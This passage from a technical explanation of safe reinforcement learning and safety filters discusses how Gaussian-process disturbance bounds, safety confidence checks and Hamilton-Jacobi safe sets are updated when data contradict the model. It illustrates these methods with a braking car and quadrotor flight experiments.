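| Arm with three joints | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Arm with three joints and damping | 64.5 | 87 |
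| Quadrotor | 85 | 95 |

Updates helped in every case, but the three-joint arm still collided in most runs. Shih and colleagues found that damping makes it easier to train a good backup policy, which suggests that the policy was a large part of the problem. Learning the mass more precisely cannot prevent collisions if the backup policy is unable to avoid the obstacle.

The safety theorem covers a fixed number of steps and requires a finite list of possible parameters that includes the true one. The simulations also added random noise to the actions, which the method did not model. Unlike a set-membership interval, the interval from the regression can move as well as shrink. If it moves to include a value it previously excluded, the robot may lose access to some states because they no longer pass the check.

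## When new data contradict the model

When new data enlarge the feasible safe set, a car inside the old set is also inside the new one. But new data can also show that the old set was too large or that the car has changed. The set then has to shrink, and the car may already be outside the corrected set.

Suppose a sensor error during a test stop leads the designers to narrow $b$ to the interval from 6.5 to 7.5, which excludes the true value of 6. A car 32 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second now counts as safe, but it hits the wall at 4 metres per second even if it immediately brakes fully. The mistake appears in the sensor data during this stop, when the car has no better action left.

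A correct model can also become wrong when conditions change. Suppose the designers have correctly narrowed $b$ to between 5 and 7 on a dry road. The car can then stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres, so it may drive at that speed 45 metres from the wall. If the road turns wet and $b$ drops to 3, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop, and no action avoids the crash. If the supervisor brakes fully at once, the car hits the wall at 11.4 metres per second instead of 20, with about a third of the energy.

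A car outside the corrected set can sometimes return to it. Suppose the designers distrust their interval from 5 to 7 and go back to the original one, from 4 to 8, while the car is at 45 metres and 20 metres per second. Its margin $V = p - v^2/8$ is now −5 metres. If the road is dry and the actual braking deceleration is still 6 m/s², the car re-enters the set after about half a second of full braking. The supervisor cannot distinguish this case from the wet road in advance, but full braking is the best action in both.

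### Updates that preserve earlier guarantees

A guarantee still holds after an update if the new set of possible models lies inside the old one. Set-membership identification always produces such *nested* sets. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* also allows other estimators, such as Bayesian linear regression, whose confidence sets can move as well as shrink. It keeps the current set unless the new one lies inside it.

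One reason Gaussian processes do not produce nested bounds is that new data can move the mean. In the earlier example, the designers expected a brake strength of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, so the 95% band ran from 4.04 to 7.96. If a test at some speed gives 3 instead of 5.5, the new band at that speed runs from 2.72 to 4.48. The new band is narrower, but its lower edge has fallen, so the feasible safe set shrinks.

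The kernel's settings, or *hyperparameters*, can change too. Fisac and colleagues refit them to the data each time they compute a new bound. Suppose a test at 10 metres per second leaves a band of ±1.49 around the estimate at 14 metres per second. If the brake's strength appears to vary faster with speed in later data, and the designers replace the 50 in the kernel with 10, the same test leaves a band of ±1.93. Between refits, surprising readings change the mean but do not widen the band, because with fixed hyperparameters the variance depends only on where the measurements were made.

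For systems that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest treating time as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. The band then widens again wherever the agent has not measured recently, and the safe set shrinks unless the agent keeps testing. This seems reasonable for a brake that wears down over months, but it helps little with a road that turns wet within a minute.

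Designers can make any sequence of bounds nested by intersecting each new bound with all the earlier ones. The certified set then never loses a state, and a backup plan that was valid under the old bound stays valid under the new one. However, a single wrong bound permanently excludes the truth. If each of ten bounds contains the truth with probability 95%, the probability that their intersection contains it may be as low as 50% (about 60% if the errors are independent). To guarantee 95% for the intersection regardless of dependence, each bound must contain the truth with probability 99.5%.

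Intersection also works badly when the system changes. If the interval was 5 to 7 on the dry road and a test on the wet road gives 2 to 4, the intersection is empty, so the designers at least know that something is wrong. A smaller change can go unnoticed. Suppose $b$ drops to 4.5, and a test reads 5.2 with an error of at most 1. The test alone gives 4.2 to 6.2, which contains the true value, but the intersection is 5 to 6.2, which excludes it. The rule of adopting only sets that lie inside the old one has the same problem, because it would discard the new interval and keep 5 to 7.

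### One correct boundary is enough

Fisac and colleagues let each new bound replace the old one, even where the new one is wider or has moved. Computing a new bound and safe set takes seconds or minutes, so they also check the current bound against incoming measurements between updates. If the measurements cast doubt on the bound, the supervisor overrides the agent before it reaches the edge of the safe set.

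The check relies on the earlier result that the disturbance bound has to be correct on only one boundary $V = \alpha$. But someone has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing in advance whether a suitable one exists. From a state $x$, the candidates are the levels between 0 and $V(x)$. With a higher level, the system would start outside the protected region, and a negative level would let it violate the constraints.

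The *global safety confidence* is the probability, given all the data so far, that at least one candidate works:

$$\gamma(x) = P\bigl(\text{for some } \alpha \in [0, V(x)]:\ d(y) \in \hat{\mathcal D}(y) \text{ for all } y \text{ with } V(y) = \alpha\bigr).$$

The agent acts freely as long as $V(x) > 0$ and $\gamma(x)$ is above a threshold $\gamma_0$. Otherwise the supervisor applies the safe policy. If the supervisor takes over when the confidence has just fallen to $\gamma_0 = 0.9$, the system stays safe for all time with probability at least 90%. The probability may be higher, since a disturbance outside the bound can be harmless.

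An override ends, and the agent regains control, as soon as $\gamma$ is above the threshold again. The safe policy can bring this about in several ways. It tends to raise $V$, which adds candidate levels. It may also take the system away from the region where the model fails, or produce measurements that support the bound.

Computing $\gamma$ requires the probability that the bound holds at many states on many level sets at once. Numerical methods can handle only about 25 points, which allows, for instance, five points on each of five levels. Fisac and colleagues therefore suggest a cautious estimate that examines each level separately, with 25 points per level, and takes the highest probability. If the bound holds on each of two levels independently with probability 0.7, it holds on at least one of them with probability 0.91, but the estimate is 0.7. The computation is still heavy to run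 on board a robot, and 25 points are few for a boundary in a state space with more than two or three dimensions.

### Confidence at the current state

The cheaper alternative looks only at the state where the system is now. The *local safety confidence* $\lambda(x)$ is the probability that $d(x)$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal D}(x)$, given all measurements, including those made after the bound was computed. For a disturbance with one component and a bound from $d_-$ to $d_+$,

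$$\lambda(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the updated mean and standard deviation at $x$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the designers computed the bound from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and $\lambda$ starts at 95%. If new measurements reduce the standard deviation to 0.8, $\lambda$ falls to 88% if the mean moves to 1 and to 72% if it moves to 1.5. If they instead leave the mean at 0 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, $\lambda$ rises to almost 100%.

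The supervisor takes over when $\lambda$ drops below a threshold $\lambda_0$, which must be below the initial 0.95. Minor deviations would constantly trigger overrides if the threshold were 0.94, but at 0.5 the agent could keep control until the bound was as likely to be wrong as right.

The local guarantee is weaker than the global one because it covers only the present moment. Fisac and colleagues also calculate how long a bound that is correct now remains correct. If the disturbance is a distance $\rho$ inside the edge of the bound, the bound holds for at least

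$$\Delta t = \frac{\rho}{(L_d + L_{\hat{\mathcal D}})\,C_f},$$

where $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{\mathcal D}}$ limit how fast the disturbance and its bound change from state to state, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state changes. With $\rho = 0.5$, both $L$ constants equal to 1 and $C_f = 10$, this is 25 milliseconds.

Whether such short notice is enough depends on how the error is spread over the state space. In the earlier example with oil on the last 5 metres before the wall, a car that measures its deceleration on the dry part finds nothing wrong, and $\lambda$ stays high until the wheels touch the oil. The local check works when the error grows gradually. If the road became steadily more slippery over 30 metres, the readings would approach the edge of the bound well before the car reached the worst part.

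Both confidences also come from the same Gaussian process, with the same hyperparameters, as the bound. If the kernel assumes too smooth a disturbance, the bound will be too narrow and the computed confidence too high. Large, repeated prediction errors will still shift the mean and trigger an override, but the thresholds $\gamma_0$ and $\lambda_0$ are true probabilities only if the prior assumptions are right.

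Akametalu and colleagues used a simpler rule in 2014. They calculated a *reliability margin* from the observed disturbance's position relative to its bound. The margin was 1 at the point deepest inside the bound, 0 at the edge and negative outside. If it fell to 0.1 or below, the supervisor raised the boundary of the allowed region to the current value of $V$. The boundary stayed there, or rose further, until a new model was ready.

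For the car with an interval from 4 to 8, a measured deceleration of 4.1 gives a reliability margin of 0.05. If $V$ is 12 metres at that moment, the supervisor will require a margin of at least 12 metres from then on, so at 20 metres per second the car must stay 62 metres from the wall instead of 50. A measured deceleration of 7.9 would have the same effect, even though stronger braking is not dangerous. The later rule of Fisac and colleagues is less restrictive in one respect, because it returns control as soon as confidence recovers, but it too reacts to errors in either direction.

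### Flights with a small drone

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on two quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target altitude. The learning algorithm adjusted the gains of the altitude controller, and a motion capture system measured the state.

The first flight began with all gains set to zero. The safety controller assumed an unknown acceleration of at most 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, and both the safe set updates and the online check were off. The target height alternated between 1.5 and 0.1 metres above the floor. The drone started in mid-air, and the untrained policy let it drop. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the supervisor commanded full thrust, and the drone came to hover just above the ground.

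For a while the drone stayed there, with control switching rapidly between the agent and the supervisor. The algorithm was *on-policy*, meaning that it learns from the results of its own actions, so learning was slow while the supervisor chose most of the actions. After about 40 seconds the agent managed to climb towards the target, and after about 60 it roughly followed the target. From then on the supervisor intervened only in the steep descents. The drone never crashed.

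Akametalu and colleagues had proposed to remedy this kind of switching by adding a penalty of $-c\log(V - V_L)$ to the learning objective, where $V_L$ is the current boundary level and $c$ is a small weight. The penalty grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary, so the agent learns to keep away from it. In a simulation of a pole on a cart, the agent trained with this penalty learned to swing the pole up sooner, and the supervisor intervened less often.

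The second flight tested updates from a conservative start. The drone began with hand-tuned gains and the same bound of 1.5 metres per second squared. After 10 seconds of flight, the system fitted a Gaussian process, used its 95% band as the new bound and computed a new safe set, which was ready about 2 seconds later. This set was too large because the Gaussian process had few data points and predicted too small a disturbance in some regions.

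Soon afterwards the drone measured disturbances that kept approaching the edge of the new bound. The local confidence fell, and the supervisor intervened several times and kept the drone away from the ground. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size. With it, the drone resumed following the target, and there were no further overrides for lack of confidence. The drone eventually flew in states that the first, conservative set had excluded, but it had never left the final set, even before that set was computed. The online check had made up for a faulty intermediate model, so not every intermediate model had to be conservative.

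In the third flight, a lighter drone followed a slow wave up and down, with no updates to the safe set. The experimenters switched on the fan about 45 seconds into the flight. It pointed slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the drone descended. Without the online check, the drone hit the ground, then hit it again when the target next led it into the disturbed region. With the check, it avoided the ground and stayed out of that region for the rest of the flight.

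The fan's effect grew gradually, so the drone could measure it while there was still room to retreat. Fisac and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that the local check is useful beyond its formal guarantee. The result shows that the check can work, but the comparison covered only one kind of disturbance. A gust that struck the drone just above the floor would have been a harder test.

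Some of the 2014 flights started with a worse bound, ten times smaller than the one used before. Without the check, the drone hit the ground twice. When the check was used, the measured disturbance was outside the bound from the beginning, so no guarantee applied. The supervisor kept raising the boundary until the drone reached the safest state under the current model, where it stayed until a new model was ready. The new safe set was about as large as the one from the original conservative bound, so learning could continue. In this test, retreating towards higher values of $V$ was good enough even though the bound was wrong everywhere. This may be because the middle of the room, away from both the floor and the ceiling, is safe under almost any model.

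### Waiting for a new set

Overrides and a raised boundary can protect the system for a while, but they may keep it from doing its task, so the designers need a corrected set soon. Until that set is ready, the system can keep operating in a smaller region where $V$ is at least some positive level and the old bound still seems to hold. This *temporary contraction* needs no new computation, because the old function $V$ already defines all the smaller sets. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) call it overly conservative and try to produce the corrected set sooner.

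They speed up the grid computation in three ways. The first is to split the system into parts that do not affect each other. Their drone model has ten state components, and a grid with about 50 points for each would have almost $10^{17}$ points. At a thousandth of a second per point, the computation would take about three million years. Close to hovering, the two horizontal motions and the vertical one are independent, so the model can be split into two systems with four components each and one with two. Each four-component system needs 5.76 million points, and the two-component system needs 10,000.

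The second is a *warm start*. The backward computation normally starts from the constraint function $l$ and lowers the values until they settle. Herbert and colleagues instead start from the old $V$, which is usually closer to the answer. If the set has to shrink everywhere, the old values are too high, and the computation lowers them to the correct ones. Where the old values are too low, they may never rise far enough, which leaves a set that is safe but smaller than it could be. But stopping before the values settle can leave dangerous states in the set, as with the robot on the slope.

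The third is to solve the problem on a coarse grid first and use that solution as the starting point on the fine grid. The table lists the computing times for the ten-component drone on a 2015 laptop, with the three parts solved one after another.

| Method | First set | Update after new wind data |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | 3.2 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Splitting and warm start | 3.2 hours | 22 minutes |
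| Splitting, warm start and coarse grid | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes |

(The paper prints a total of 2.7 hours for the first set, but the times it gives for the three parts add up to 3.2.)

In a full simulation, the drone was flying a figure of eight when wind appeared in one corner of the room. The drone withdrew into a smaller region. Updates took 206.6 seconds on average, with the same computer also running the controller and the simulator. That is a long time for a drone to be confined, but the earlier method could not have produced a set at all.

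Herbert and colleagues also repeated the fan experiment in simulation, using a drone with only two state components. They first assumed a disturbance of at most 0.3 metres per second squared, but the simulated fan added up to 3.0 on average near the floor. The drone contracted its set and collected data. With the warm start, computing the new set took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. This hardly shortened the wait, because collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time, so computing the set faster is no longer the main priority for small systems.

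The new data showed that the wind was pushing the drone upwards, away from the floor, so the updated set let it descend again. In hindsight, the contraction had been unnecessary. The set also contracted occasionally before the fan was on, only because of measurement noise.

Akametalu (2018), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, changed the value function itself so that the computation could start anywhere. The ordinary recursion has many solutions, as the parked car showed, so the answer can depend on the starting point. Akametalu discounts the future:

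$$Z(x) = L + \inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \bigl(l(\xi(t)) - L\bigr)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on $l$ and $c$ is the discount rate. This function has a recursion with only one solution, and any starting values lead to it.

Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. A state is certainly safe only if $Z(x) > L(1 - e^{-c\tau})$, where $\tau$ is the longest time that can pass before the worst moment of a trajectory. If $L$ is 100 metres, $c$ is 0.001 per second and $\tau$ is 10 seconds, the threshold is about 1 metre. A larger discount rate $c$ makes the computation converge faster but raises the threshold.

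### Detecting a change and returning to the set

Fisac and colleagues check whether the model is still correct, but a supervisor could also check whether the system is still safe. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for the second approach because a change in conditions does not always lead to failure, as with the drone that withdrew from a helpful wind. Its monitor predicts how well the system will satisfy its safety requirement and adjusts the width of its predictions as errors occur. This method, *adaptive conformal prediction*, guarantees coverage under any change of conditions. In its usual form, however, the guarantee applies to the share of correct predictions over a long run, so errors can cluster just after a change, when the supervisor most needs the prediction.

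The paper's examples of recovery restore some of an image classifier's accuracy in bad weather by removing noise or adjusting contrast. This can help a car detect the wall, but it does not give the car more room to stop.

Learned models of camera images raise a similar question, because the camera may show something that the training data did not include. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) monitors the uncertainty of such a model's predictions. In a task with Jenga blocks, changing the colour of the target block left the uncertainty below the threshold, and the filter still worked. When the image differed greatly from the training data, the model became unreliable. The paper's response is to stop the robot. Stopping is probably safe for a robot arm next to a stack of blocks, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second may not be able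 to stop safely.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) keeps the robot running and adapts the filter to the size of recent prediction errors. This improved safety over existing methods in simulation and on hardware. But the method can adapt only after errors have occurred, and the paper claims no formal safety guarantee for it. The theorem behind the error estimates also assumes that the calibration runs resemble those in deployment. The filter itself can break this assumption, because calibration runs without recovery actions provide little evidence of how the model performs once the filter starts to intervene.

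None of these methods provides a way to return a system to its corrected set if it is already outside. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) addresses this case. It considers a filter that refines its value function while the system runs, when weaker actuators, larger disturbances or new obstacles shrink the true set. The refinement eventually converges to a safe function, but until then the system may be in a state that the old function wrongly classifies as safe.

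The paper suggests two ways to encourage a return. If the agent is heading for a target position, the supervisor can replace the target with the closest state inside the current safe set. Alternatively, it can make the barrier condition stricter in proportion to how fast the barrier function itself is falling:

$$\dot h(x,u) + \frac{h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{old}}(x)}{\Delta} \ge -r\,h_{\text{new}}(x),$$

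where $\Delta$ is the time between updates.

Neither is guaranteed to work. For the car on the wet road, changing from $p - v^2/10$ to $p - v^2/6$ lowers $h$ by 26.7 metres at 20 metres per second. If $\Delta$ is 2 seconds, the extra term is −13.3 metres per second. With $r = 1$ per second, full braking meets the stricter condition at 90 metres from the wall, but no action meets it at 70 metres, although the car could still stop with more than 3 metres to spare. A supervisor that used this condition would therefore need full braking as a backup when its program has no solution.

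The alternative is to keep enough safety margin before the change happens. *SAFTER* (2026), a filter for robots that meet conditions outside their training, corrects the agent's commands so that a backup trajectory into a recovery set always exists. Its theorem guarantees that a system that starts in the certified set stays there and that its commands stay within their limits. The guarantee applies to a continuous-time model of the robot, and the conditions on the backup trajectory are checked only at selected moments. It does not cover delay in a real controller, what happens between those moments, or errors in a simplified model.

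Such a reserve also has to be large enough for the change that occurs. To stop in time after a sudden drop in $b$ to 3, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must keep 66.7 metres from the wall even on a dry road, where the dry-road model requires only 40. Designers who plan for that drop give up much of the room they gained from the dry-road data.
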